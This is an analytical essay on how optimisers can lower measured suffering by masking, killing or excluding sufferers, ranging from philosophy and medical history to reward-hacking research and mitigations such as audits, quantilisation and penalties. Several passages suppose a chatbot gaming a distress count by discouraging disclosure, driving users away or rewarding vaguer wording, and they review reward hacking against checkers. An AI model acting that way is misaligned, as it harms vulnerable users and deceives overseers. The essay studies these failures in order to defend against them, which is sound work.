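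In May, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. If the woman with the pills asked a week later how much of a medicine is dangerous, the question would no longer look innocent. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the model's score for safe replies rose by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm spread over several conversations, and by 52% in those involving harm to others. OpenAI wrote the test conversations to resemble dangerous situations, so the scores don't measure whether any real person felt better or worse afterwards.

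### Lowering the distress count without helping

In its published work, OpenAI uses signs of distress to decide when ChatGPT should take more care, and then scores the replies. It doesn't describe rewarding a model for reducing the number of distressed users it detects. But that would be a tempting target for a company that wanted to show its chatbot was good for people. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of users it detected would break down much as a count of complaints does:

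D = U × s × e × d,

where U is the number of users, s is the share in distress, e is the share of those who express it to the chatbot, and d is the share of those whom the detector recognises. Suppose a chatbot has a million users. If 1% are in distress, 30% of them mention it and the detector recognises half of those, it will flag 1,500 people, or 0.15%.

Relief would lower s. If the chatbot helped half of the distressed users recover, the count would fall to 750. Other changes could produce the same fall. What follows is inference except where a study is named.

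The chatbot could steer people away from talking about their distress, which would lower e, the share of distressed people who speak openly. A user who mentioned feeling hopeless might get a cheerful remark and a question about weekend plans. If this halved e, the count would again be 750. No study has found a chatbot doing this to reduce a distress score, but related behaviour is well documented. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot talked people out of making bookings that would have exposed an error, and the chatbots that Meta trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions.

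Users could also learn to phrase things differently, which would lower d. If every mention of suicide brought up the same list of phone numbers and ended normal conversation, people who wanted to talk might start writing that they were "tired" instead. The chatbot could encourage this just by responding more warmly to the vaguer wording, and training could favour that pattern because it produced fewer detections. These users would be just as distressed, but harder to find in an emergency.

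Finally, the chatbot could drive distressed people elsewhere. If half of the 1,500 flagged users left because its replies were so cold, the flagged share would be about 0.075% (750 of the remaining 999,250). This would be exclusion, since their suffering would continue uncounted. Han and colleagues showed that training can make a chatbot end conversations needlessly, but their chatbot was trained to attract heart reactions, and nobody has shown that distressed users left as a result. A fall in use can also be a good sign. A woman might stop writing to ChatGPT at night because she has started talking to her sister, or because she has moved to a chatbot with no safeguards. The company's data would look the same in both cases, so finding out which had happened would require asking her.

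### Training for long-term well-being

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose asking people later. They argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would opt in to this mode and could pick its role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The paper cites a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it.

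One example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's silence means a loss of romantic interest. Each time, the AI system gives the comforting answer that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but after weeks of them the user may still not have faced the likely truth that the other person has lost interest. Training that rates each reply separately does not penalise this pattern.

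One proposal describes three kinds of training signal. The cheapest would score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. A more expensive method would train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive would follow people for days or weeks and compare whole conversations by their results, such as less regret or more progress towards a goal. Researchers could also use established questionnaires on life satisfaction.

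Critics might say that such measurements are too noisy to train on and too intrusive to collect. Few people will answer a follow-up, many things besides a chatbot affect their lives, and a company would have to keep records of its users' troubles. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already train on engagement and similar measures, which also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits the effects. They would collect as little data as possible, only from people who consent, and at first use it to test models rather than train them. This answers the privacy objection better than the one about noise, because people who volunteer and then reply weeks later may differ from those too unwell to do either.

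Another objection is paternalism, since a company would decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues answer that people would choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever it disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because default settings and labels also influence what people choose, and they want outsiders to be able to check these too. Their target is well-being, which can differ from less suffering. They point out that an athlete may value a hard training session that hurts, so a coach that raised well-being could sometimes add to a person's discomfort.

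Long-term measures can be gamed as well. People may report less regret because they made better decisions or because they became surer that bad ones were right. Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot made people surer that they were right. A model trained to minimise regret might therefore keep telling the man who shouted at his sister that he had nothing to apologise for, and it could be rewarded when he reported no regret a month later. Anderson and colleagues also list better relationships among the outcomes to measure. It would be harder for a model to score well through flattery if the man were asked whether he and his sister were speaking again.

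## What if the sufferer is changed, killed or left out of the count?

Asking the man whether he and his sister are speaking again would make it harder to mistake flattery for help. But a more accurate measure protects people only up to a point, because an optimiser can lower suffering by changing or killing those who suffer, or lower the measured total by leaving them out.

### What a perfect meter would miss

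A perfect meter would show exactly how much a person is suffering, whatever they say and however calm they look. It would read ten for the man on the surgical ward who answered five when his pain was a ten. It would also correctly read zero for the patient whom the doctor sedated so deeply that he no longer woke. Masking is a fault in the measure, but removal can happen even when the measure is perfect, because the goal of reducing suffering takes no account of the patient's recovery, his plans or whether he agreed. The meter would also miss the suffering of the woman with dementia if nobody attached it to her.

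Grief might seem to protect people, since a perfect meter would register it. Suppose ten people live in a remote care home and have no relatives elsewhere. Each has 5 units of suffering ahead, and each death adds 1 unit of grief for every survivor. If the manager painlessly killed k residents, the suffering still to come would be

T = (10 − k)(5 + k).

With no deaths the total is 50. One death raises it to 54 because the survivors grieve, so a manager who tried one small change at a time would go no further. Ten deaths bring it down to 0 because nobody is left to suffer. Adding a penalty of 4 units per death wouldn't protect the residents, since killing all ten would score 40, which is still below 50. A penalty of 6 would protect them, but not the residents of a second home who each had 7 units of suffering ahead.

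### Popper's rule and Smart's ruler

The philosophical debate about this problem grew out of a few notes in *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper's defence of democracy. Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, whereas someone who is doing well has no similar claim to more happiness. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain, and feared that a government trying to maximise happiness would tend towards benevolent dictatorship.

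R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, gave the view its name and its best-known objection. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so if reducing suffering were the only duty, the ruler would have to use the weapon. The same reasoning would favour killing individuals, and Smart suggested that the state could issue licences for this. Even a painful killing might be justified, since a stabbing is brief and would spare the victim years of toothache and illness.

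Popper had set two other principles beside the first: tolerate the tolerant, and resist tyranny. Smart expected this defence, and replied that people should resist tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, but that nobody would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, reports Popper's answer. Popper accepted that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the test of a right action, but he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed in a later paper, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian. Popper's own notes support this reading, since he describes the principle there as "admittedly not the only one". Smart's objection therefore does not apply to Popper, but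 it does apply to any optimiser whose only goal is to lower total suffering.

### What could stop the ruler?

Many people would say the weapon would destroy much that is good. Ord argues that this is why most of us want humanity to continue, and that a strict negative utilitarian can't give this reason. He adds that if only suffering counted, the best health system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

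This reply protects people least when their lives are going badly. If a patient's remaining months will contain more misery than pleasure, counting both still favours his death. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) points out that counting both can also justify killing people whose lives are going well. Suppose the present population has 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering ahead, and the ruler could painlessly replace it with a population that has 200 and 80. A traditional utilitarian, who subtracts suffering from happiness, would prefer the replacement because its total is 120 rather than 60. A negative utilitarian would refuse because suffering would double. Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism.

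Requiring consent gives people firmer protection. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, still gives priority to suffering but adds a second basic need, to run one's own life. If humankind has chosen to go on living, nobody may press a button that would end humanity, and those who disagree may end only their own lives. Häyry still thinks a unanimous decision to die out would be rational, though not a duty. When meeting one person's needs would frustrate another's, his theory doesn't immediately settle what to do, and further ethical analysis is needed.

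Requiring consent would protect the man on the surgical ward however bleak his future looked, but the rule is harder to apply to those who can neither agree nor refuse. Häyry suggests presuming that animals want to live, because they avoid danger, but he doesn't extend the presumption to embryos and fetuses. So applying the rule still requires someone to decide whose behaviour counts as a refusal.

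In his notes, Popper also questions the means. He observes that the harm done by a drastic measure is usually more certain than the distant benefit meant to justify it. He asks whether other means would achieve the same result with less harm, and whether anyone may sacrifice one generation for the next. He does accept some harmful means, such as a surgeon cutting off a limb to save a life. These cautions would give a real ruler strong reasons not to use the weapon, since the ruler couldn't be sure that it was painless or would kill everyone. They are weaker in Smart's example, because Smart assumes both.

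Knutsson and Vinding (2024), who give suffering priority, reply in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that the objection defeats at most one theory. A person can put suffering first and still hold that killing is wrong, or that death harms anyone who wants to live. Even someone who cared only about suffering might have reason to keep people alive, because people relieve one another's suffering. Knutsson adds that human extinction would leave wild animals without help, and that creatures able to suffer could evolve again.

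The practical replies depend on facts that might change. For example, a ruler who could sterilise the planet would not need to worry about what evolved next. Knutsson also considers the reply that a good utilitarian would develop habits that rule out mass killing. He finds it incomplete, because killing everyone could still be the right act under utilitarianism even if a person with good habits would never do it. Objections based on rights and consent are more dependable because they rule out the act itself.

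### Pain that no longer bothers the patient

An optimiser could lower measured suffering without killing anyone by changing how much people mind what they feel. In a lobotomy, a surgeon cuts connections between the front of the brain and the rest. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935, and the American doctors Walter Freeman and James Watts later used it on people with severe pain, often from cancer. Afterwards, many of these patients said they still had the pain but it no longer bothered them. They seldom complained or asked for drugs.

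Some of these patients probably did suffer less. They said so, and they could still report the pain, so they hadn't just lost the ability to describe it. But the operation often left people apathetic, and patients who rarely start conversations will rarely complain. Patients who seemed indifferent to their cancer pain could also protest loudly at a pinprick. The operation may have ended their dread of what the cancer pain meant without dulling the pain of a new injury. That would fit the case of Cassell's patient, who needed far more codeine once she knew that her leg pain came from cancer.

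Even when lobotomy reduced suffering, it wasn't relief in the full sense, because it damaged the patient in other ways. It could also cause seizures, incontinence and death. A dying man whom no drug could help might reasonably have accepted those risks. But most of the tens of thousands of Americans who had lobotomies were psychiatric patients. Many of them never agreed to the operation, and an overcrowded hospital could count it as a success if it made them quiet.

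Brain damage occasionally produces a similar state, called pain asymbolia, which Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in the 1920s. People with the condition can tell that a pinprick is painful, but they don't pull away and may even smile. This is stronger evidence of reduced suffering than the lobotomy reports, because neither their words nor their behaviour shows distress. But they often also ignore threats, such as a fist swung towards the face. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the ordinary way, so they have lost more than the unpleasantness of pain. The condition also puts them at risk of serious injury.

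Nobody could safely induce pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but aren't distressed by it. Doctors have linked it to damage to the insula, yet a patient known as Roger lost most of his insula and still suffered intensely.

### Blind hens and livestock that feel less pain

Hens in crowded barns peck out one another's feathers. Some hens carry a gene that makes them blind from hatching, and experiments in the 1980s suggested that blind hens kept more of their feathers. If the aim is to reduce suffering in barns that will exist anyway, farmers apparently ought to breed blind hens, but most people find the idea repugnant. The philosopher Paul Thompson called this the blind chicken problem.

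Breeding blind hens is easier to defend than blinding sighted ones, because a hen that hatches blind never had sight to lose. The philosopher Bernard Rollin proposed that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parents were, and a blind hen that nobody pecked might meet that standard. But feathers are only one sign of how a hen is doing, and a blind hen might keep hers and still be frightened by every noise or struggle to find water. Less pecking would also let farmers crowd the barn further. If blindness cut each hen's suffering by 20% and the farmer then kept 30% more hens, total suffering would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

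In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver proposed engineering livestock that would still detect injuries, and so protect themselves, but would mind them less. He drew on experiments in which mice lacking two enzymes reacted normally to brief heat but much less than other mice to inflammation and nerve damage. Shriver argued that if people were going to keep eating factory-farmed meat, the animals should at least suffer less.

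Those experiments are weak evidence that suffering fell. The same enzymes help mice form lasting memories, so a mouse without them might feel an injury as badly and fail to learn from it. The proposal also relied on the anterior cingulate's role in making pain unpleasant, but Roger had almost none of his left and still found pain unpleasant. Pain is only one source of suffering on a farm. A sow that didn't mind her sores could still be bored in her crate and distressed when workers took her piglets.

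One objection to breeding farm animals to suffer less is that it removes a reason to change the farm, so the farmer is less likely to give them more room and the public is less likely to stop buying the meat. This objection is stronger than the common one that such breeding wrongs the animal itself, which is hard to show if the animal is better off than any the farm would otherwise have kept.

### Sedation at the end of life

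A woman with lung cancer has perhaps two days to live and is fighting for breath despite morphine. She says goodbye to her children and asks her doctor to let her sleep. The doctor gives her a sedative and raises the dose until she seems comfortable. She dies the next day without waking. This is palliative sedation, usually done with midazolam, and many people who would condemn the doctor on the surgical ward would approve of it.

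Both doctors ended suffering by ending consciousness, and the meter would read zero for both patients. But the woman asked for sedation, other treatments had failed, and she had almost no waking life left. The man on the ward had not agreed, and might have gone home in a week. Guidelines usually reserve continuous deep sedation for people expected to die within hours or days, and the Dutch guideline sets a limit of about two weeks. The limit matters partly because a deeply sedated person can't eat or drink, so someone with months to live could die of dehydration before the disease killed them.

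A 2015 Cochrane review examined 14 studies and found no evidence that palliative sedation shortened life. None of the studies assigned patients to treatment at random, so the sedated and unsedated groups may have differed from the start. A sedative can mask pain without ending it, so doctors have good reason to continue a sedated patient's painkillers.

People disagree more about sedating patients whose distress is not physical, such as a man who can't bear waiting to die. His distress is suffering as much as breathlessness is, but it may come and go, and it is harder for doctors to know when they have tried everything else. One compromise is to sedate him for a day, let him wake and ask him again. If a patient can no longer speak, relatives may have to decide, and they too may want the ordeal to end. If a hospital rewarded low distress scores in the last week of life, its staff would have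 a reason to sedate sooner and ask fewer questions. That would be more like sedating agitated nursing home residents than like the care the woman with lung cancer chose.

### Surgery on newborns

Well into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a review, cites a report that 77% of newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received only a muscle relaxant, with or without nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Jill Lawson, an American mother, discovered that her premature son Jeffrey had undergone this operation in 1985 with a paralysing drug and nothing for the pain, and she campaigned publicly to change the practice.

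Doctors had several reasons for discounting babies' cries. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988, reprinted from 1987) traces the belief that newborns feel no pain to early studies that treated their reactions as reflexes not involving the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Others argued that babies couldn't interpret pain because they didn't remember it, or that a high pain threshold would protect them during birth. Many pointed out that some of a baby's nerves lack a full coating of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, says that clinicians in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates, which were real, rather than evidence that babies felt nothing.

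Anand and Hickey answered the argument that babies can't feel pain because their nerves lack myelin. Adults also carry pain signals along fibres with little or no myelin. Missing myelin only slows the signal, and the signal has a shorter distance to travel in a baby. They also cited studies in which trained listeners could reliably tell cries of pain from cries of hunger or fear.

Anand's own trials gave doctors a reason to change their practice even if they still doubted that babies felt pain. In one, 16 premature babies had the heart operation under nitrous oxide and curare, and some also received the opioid fentanyl. Those without fentanyl had higher adrenaline and cortisol levels for up to 24 hours, needed more help with breathing after surgery and had more complications. In another trial, of 36 newborns having other operations, those who also received the anaesthetic halothane had smaller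 hormonal responses.

Stress hormones can rise in an unconscious patient, so these results don't prove that the babies suffered. Anand and Hickey acknowledged that, strictly speaking, they were discussing nociception. They also described studies of circumcision, in which babies were awake. In one randomised study, 90% of circumcised babies showed altered sleep, alertness or crying for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. A mere reflex would be unlikely to cause changes that lasted this long. Another study found no such changes in babies who had received a local anaesthetic.

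The babies couldn't cry during surgery because curare had paralysed them. The paralysis masked their distress, and doctors didn't look for it because they believed newborns felt nothing.

In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics said that doctors should not withhold anaesthesia solely because of a baby's age. Anand and Hickey published a further trial in 1992, of 45 newborns having heart surgery. Four of the 15 given lighter anaesthesia died, compared with none of the 30 given deep anaesthesia with a powerful opioid. The trial was small, but it challenged the assumption that lighter anaesthesia was safer. *New techniques, new challenges*, a paper on newborn care, says that clinicians were nevertheless slow to absorb this.

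### Who decides whose suffering counts?

Exclusion can also be partial. A hospital might in effect minimise

M = Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is how much patient i suffers and wᵢ is how seriously staff take it. If they give one group half the weight of everyone else, a patient in that group whose suffering is 10 will wait while they treat someone whose suffering is 6. A perfect meter would not correct this, because the error lies in the weights.

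The people who set the weights often gain from setting them low, as slaveholders did from Cartwright's claim about insensitivity to pain. Similar beliefs have outlasted slavery. In a 2016 American study, about half of the white medical students and trainee doctors believed at least one false claim about racial differences, for example that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

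Usefulness could bias judgements about machines in the same way. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain built in 2080. Experts in the story think she is probably conscious, but most people ignore or reject the idea, partly because they expect emulations to be very useful. Those deciding whether to count her would also profit from her work. The story is not evidence that any machine can suffer.

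Nazi Germany left people with disabilities and mental illnesses out of the count and also killed them. Hitler's written authorisation called the killing a "mercy death". Doctors selected victims largely from forms that recorded their diagnosis, how long they had been in an institution and whether they could work. Most of the doctors never met the patients, and nobody asked the patients whether they wanted to die. Some victims understood where the buses were taking them and begged or fought to stay, but the forms had no place to record this. By August 1941 staff had killed about 70,000 people in gas chambers.

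## Can several signals together resist gaming?

A second signal can sometimes reveal that someone has distorted the first. For example, a patient given a paralysing drug can't grimace, but she may describe the pain once the drug wears off. Combining signals doesn't help people who are left out of the measurements altogether.

### What each action does to each signal

The table below shows how seven actions would probably affect six signals in a person who is awake and in severe pain from an injury. "Choice" means trying to escape the pain or avoid its source. A question mark means there is little or no direct evidence. The NPS and SIIPS are the two brain signatures that researchers tested with a placebo cream.

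| Action | Report at the time | Later report | Cortisol | Brain signature | Expression | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective painkiller | Falls | Falls | Falls? | Falls with strong opioids | Falls | Falls? |
| Placebo | Falls | Falls? | Uncertain | NPS stays, SIIPS falls | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Paralysing drug | Unavailable | Stays | Stays? | Stays? | Falls | Unavailable until the drug wears off |
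| Deep sedation | Unavailable | Falls | Uncertain | Uncertain | Falls | Unavailable |
| Amnesic drug | Stays | Falls | Stays? | Stays? | Stays | Stays, but may fall later? |
| Cortisol blocker | Stays? | Stays? | Falls | Stays? | Stays? | Stays? |
| Threat of punishment | Falls | Falls | Stays or rises? | Stays? | Falls? | Falls? |

Asking the patient twice exposes the amnesic drug, because she complains of pain at the time and denies it the next day. A blank face followed by a report of agony exposes paralysis, and low cortisol in a patient who keeps complaining points to a cortisol blocker. Threats are harder to detect. If a patient says her pain has gone but her NPS hasn't changed, she may be afraid to complain, or a placebo may really have helped her. The disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

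Most pairs of signals fail under sedation because no signal reliably stays high. A sedated patient can't speak or choose, her face relaxes, and she will probably remember nothing. Her cortisol may stay raised, but that can also happen in an unconscious patient, so it wouldn't show whether she was suffering.

Combining signals can still protect patients by making masking more expensive. The hospital director in the earlier example bought relief only when masking cost more than 2 units a point. Suppose her target now combines a pain rating, a facial score and a cortisol level, which cost 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units a point to mask. If the target is the average of the three, she can lower it by a point by taking 3 points off the pain rating for 1.5 units, so she still starts with masking. If the target is whichever signal is worst, she has to mask all three, which costs 3 units a point, so she buys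 relief instead.

A sedative that lowered all three signals together for 1 unit would defeat both targets. Judging patients by their worst signal also causes more false alarms. If each signal wrongly indicates pain in 10% of comfortable patients, and the errors are independent, at least one will be wrong in 27% of them (1 − 0.9³).

### How well do combined sensors estimate pain?

Engineers have trained programs to estimate pain from several bodily signals together. *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain* (Camacho-Navas, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 studies, 36 of which used machine learning, and found no objective method that clinics had widely accepted. One commercial monitor, built for patients under general anaesthesia, combines pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement. Its score correlates only mildly with pain in people who are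 awake.

The public dataset that appeared most often in the review comes from volunteers who felt heat on one arm. Researchers found the temperatures at which each volunteer first felt pain and could no longer tolerate it, then added two levels in between. Pouromran, Radhakrishnan and Kamarthi's *Exploration of physiological sensors, features, and machine learning models* (2021) used data from 87 of these volunteers to train programs to estimate the level, from 0 (no pain) to 4 (the strongest heat). With skin conductance alone, the best program was wrong by 0.93 levels on average, and adding heart and muscle signals didn't reduce the error. Always guessing 2 would give an average error of 1.2, so the sensors removed less than a quarter of the error. Telling the strongest heat from no pain was easier, and a similar program was right 83% of the time.

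Combining signals adds little in other systems too. *PainFormer* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 89% from combined signals, only marginally better than skin conductance alone. In a harder shared test, programs must distinguish no pain, low pain and high pain, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. *Efficient Pain Recognition via Respiration Signals* (2025) lists systems that scored between 47% and 56% on this test by combining video of the face with measurements of blood oxygen in the brain. A system that used only the brain measurements scored 55%. According to *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025), the test data came from 12 volunteers, so small differences between systems mean little.

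Subramanian, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Pain Recognition in Postoperative Patients*, used data from 20 patients in hospital after surgery. They reported an average accuracy of over 80% across pain levels, after adjusting for how common each level was. Breathing rate alone generally did better than the combined signals. *Real-Time Pain Assessment from Electrodermal Activity Using Deep Learning*, however, cites reviews that found combined signals were often more reliable than single ones. An extra signal adds noise as well as information, and a study of 20 people gives a program few examples from which to learn to ignore the noise.

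Combining sensors doesn't remove the faults of self-reports if the program learns from those reports. Subramanian's team trained its programs on patients' ratings from 0 to 10, and most of the studies that Camacho-Navas and colleagues tabulate used a similar scale. Even the heat levels depended on what each volunteer called painful or intolerable. *Automated Vision-Based Sensing of Paediatric Pain Using 2D-Facial Landmark Trajectories* used observers' ratings of children instead, so the accuracy it reports measures agreement with those observers.

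Berger and Baria (2022) point out in *Assessing Pain Research* that incentives can push self-reports up or down. If every patient on a ward underreports their pain by 2 points for fear of delaying their discharge, a program trained on their ratings will learn to underestimate pain by 2 points as well. It will look accurate when the hospital tests it against the same patients' ratings.

An optimiser could also concentrate on the sensor that matters most. Hyoscine, the drug that blocked women's memories in twilight sleep, also reduces sweating, so it might lower both a skin-conductance score and the suffering reported the next day.

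### Checks outside the target

Evaluators can leave some signals out of the target and use them only for audits. American inspectors used prescription records this way to uncover the rise in anticonvulsant prescribing in nursing homes. Berger and Baria suggest another candidate, the sound of a patient's voice, which people find harder to control than a numerical rating.

An audit needs to use different information from the measure it checks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot that considered up to 75 possible movements and made the one that a checking program scored highest. The researchers had deliberately put errors into the checker. In one analysis they allowed only movements that the checker predicted to be safe, but the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 to 161 as the candidates increased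 from 5 to 75. A wider search found more movements that wrongly looked safe, and no filter based on the checker's own predictions could remove them. Managers can still game a separate audit if they find out what it measures, and they have a reason to do so if their hospital dismisses those who fail it.

Independent interviewers can catch practices that affect only a few patients if they do enough interviews. If a practice affects 1% of patients, they need about 300 random interviews for a 95% chance of meeting at least one affected patient. An independent research nurse collected the ratings in the British cancer trial, but on a ward under pressure, staff could coach patients before such interviews, discharge the unhappiest before the interviewer arrived or give an amnesic drug. Interviewers who came only the next day would have missed most of the propofol pain in the Belgian study.

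Stopping a drug or removing a restriction can show what it was hiding, as when slaughterhouse inspectors have the immobilising current turned off or the UCSF team pauses a patient's brain stimulation. But pain also returns when a good painkiller wears off, so its return doesn't prove that the drug was only hiding it. It helps to ask what the person felt under the drug. After curare, Scott Smith could say he had been able to feel pain throughout, whereas a patient waking from midazolam may have forgotten. An optimiser could get round these checks by choosing drugs that erase memory, or changes that nobody can reverse, such as a lobotomy.

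People who can safely complain or leave can contradict a flattering score. Similarly, sheep that could hardly struggle against the immobilising current avoided it when they were free to choose. For people to be safe, someone outside the institution must receive their complaints, and those who leave must be able to keep their care and their passports. An institution could still raise its average by encouraging its unhappiest residents to leave, so somebody has to follow up those who go. This check isn't available for newborns and sedated patients, who can't complain or leave.

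Counting missing pain ratings as the worst possible score removes one of the rewards for sedation. Suppose eight patients on a ward of ten rate their pain at 3 out of 10, and staff have sedated the other two. The average is 2.4 if the sedated patients count as zeros, 3 if the hospital leaves them out and 4.4 if they count as tens. Under the last rule, sedating someone makes the ward look worse. Staff could respond by inventing answers, as some volunteers with paper diaries apparently did. The rule would also penalise the doctor who sedated the dying woman at her request. An outsider could approve exceptions, but doctors might then abuse them, as some apparently abused the exception for schizophrenia.

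Inspectors can also measure causes of suffering, such as injuries, hunger and crowding, because sedation doesn't heal a pressure sore or fill an empty stomach. Grandin's slaughterhouse audits similarly recorded why each animal bellowed. But a farm could give hungry pigs bulky feed with little food value, or kill injured ones before an inspection. Measuring causes also misses suffering that has no visible source, such as Arthur Frank's during the month he waited for his biopsy.

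### Stopping early

None of these examples tested a defence against an optimiser free to look for ways round it. Another approach is to limit how hard the optimiser searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five options, which could stand for five things ward staff might do for a patient in pain.

| Option | How often staff choose it | Score | Real benefit |
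|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Staff following their habits achieve an average benefit of 0.31. If a program instead draws several options at random, in these proportions, and keeps the one with the highest score, the average benefit rises to about 0.68 with eight draws, because the program usually finds C. With more draws, it finds D and then E more often, so the benefit falls towards 0.10 while the score keeps rising.

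The program should therefore stop at eight draws, but you can't tell that from the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the selection methods it studies, the true benefit has at most one peak. Finding the peak requires a sample of true scores, which has to be collected only once. Aouad and colleagues could test their formula for how far to optimise because they used a large model's verdicts in place of the truth. For suffering, the nearest substitute is a set of careful, independent interviews, which may also be wrong.

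Developers can also update the measure as the optimiser changes its behaviour. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a learned measure of people's preferences. Each round of retraining reduced the harm from over-optimisation, but the gains began to level off after three rounds.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation means choosing at random from the best-scoring share of ordinary actions instead of always taking the top one. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the idea, which came from Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. In the five-option example, the top 20% of what staff ordinarily do consists of C, D and E. A program that chose among these in their usual proportions would achieve a benefit of 0.79. If it used only the top 4%, it would choose D or E, and the benefit would be 0.36.

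The method guarantees that a program choosing from the top share q will take any given action at most 1/q times as often as people ordinarily do. If staff do something terrible in one decision in 10,000, a program that chooses from the top 10% will do it at most once in 1,000. That risk is small for a single decision, but a hospital that makes 1,000 such decisions a week could expect up to one disaster a week.

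*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a determined optimiser might choose only among bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. In the 1980s, a program that used ordinary medical practice as its heap would have kept paralysing newborns for surgery with little or no pain relief.

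Tests of quantilisation have given mixed results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried it on three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being further to the right, so the full optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilisation did better than full optimisation in all three tasks. It did substantially better than imitating human players in one task, when it used the top 1% of their attempts, and somewhat worse in the other two.

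Khattar and colleagues tried a related method, in which the robot chose movements at random but was more likely to choose those with higher scores. When the checker was wrong about how strongly the arm would respond, moderate randomness raised the share of tasks completed safely from about 48% to between 52% and 53%. Too much randomness removed most of the benefit of having a checker.

### Penalising unusual behaviour

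An optimiser can also lose points for departing from what people ordinarily do. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan prove that a suitable penalty can prevent an optimiser from doing worse than ordinary behaviour. Their program maximises

score − λ × departure, with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is how much the score ordinarily varies and r is its correlation with the true goal. A correlation of 0.9 sounds high, but the penalty is still 44% as strong as it would be if r were close to zero.

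In one test, a program chose insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient. The true goal was the patient's health, but the score gave priority to saving money on insulin. Without a penalty, optimising for this score left the patient far less healthy than ordinary treatment did. Penalising unusual doses didn't solve the problem, because doses that were each only slightly too small could together cause dangerous blood sugar levels. Penalising unusual blood sugar as well worked much better. For a hospital, this suggests checking patients' resulting condition as well as their treatment.

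The table gives the true results for this and two other simulations. The traffic program controlled a few cars. Its target was a high average speed, which it achieved by blocking slip roads. The pandemic program set lockdown rules without accounting for the political damage they would do. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | No penalty | Best penalty | Trained on the true goal | Share of possible gain kept |
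|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

The penalty prevented disaster in all three, but in the pandemic it also gave up about four-fifths of the possible improvement. Even these figures are optimistic. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that the earlier team tuned its method using the true goal, which nobody can do in practice. Liu and colleagues instead trained programs to do as well as possible under the worst true goal compatible with the correlation. This improved the worst-case results, though they still had to choose a value for the correlation. They also tested a method combining several learned measures, which improved only a little on ordinary behaviour.

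Penalties can also miss rare, extreme gaming. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, an optimiser can get an enormous average score while hardly departing from ordinary behaviour, as AI developers commonly measure departure. For example, a program that behaved normally 999 times in 1,000 and then found an error worth a million points would average about 1,000 points. Capping the rating at 10 prevents this. The penalty that Laidlaw's team recommends is also harsher on very unusual behaviour than the common one.

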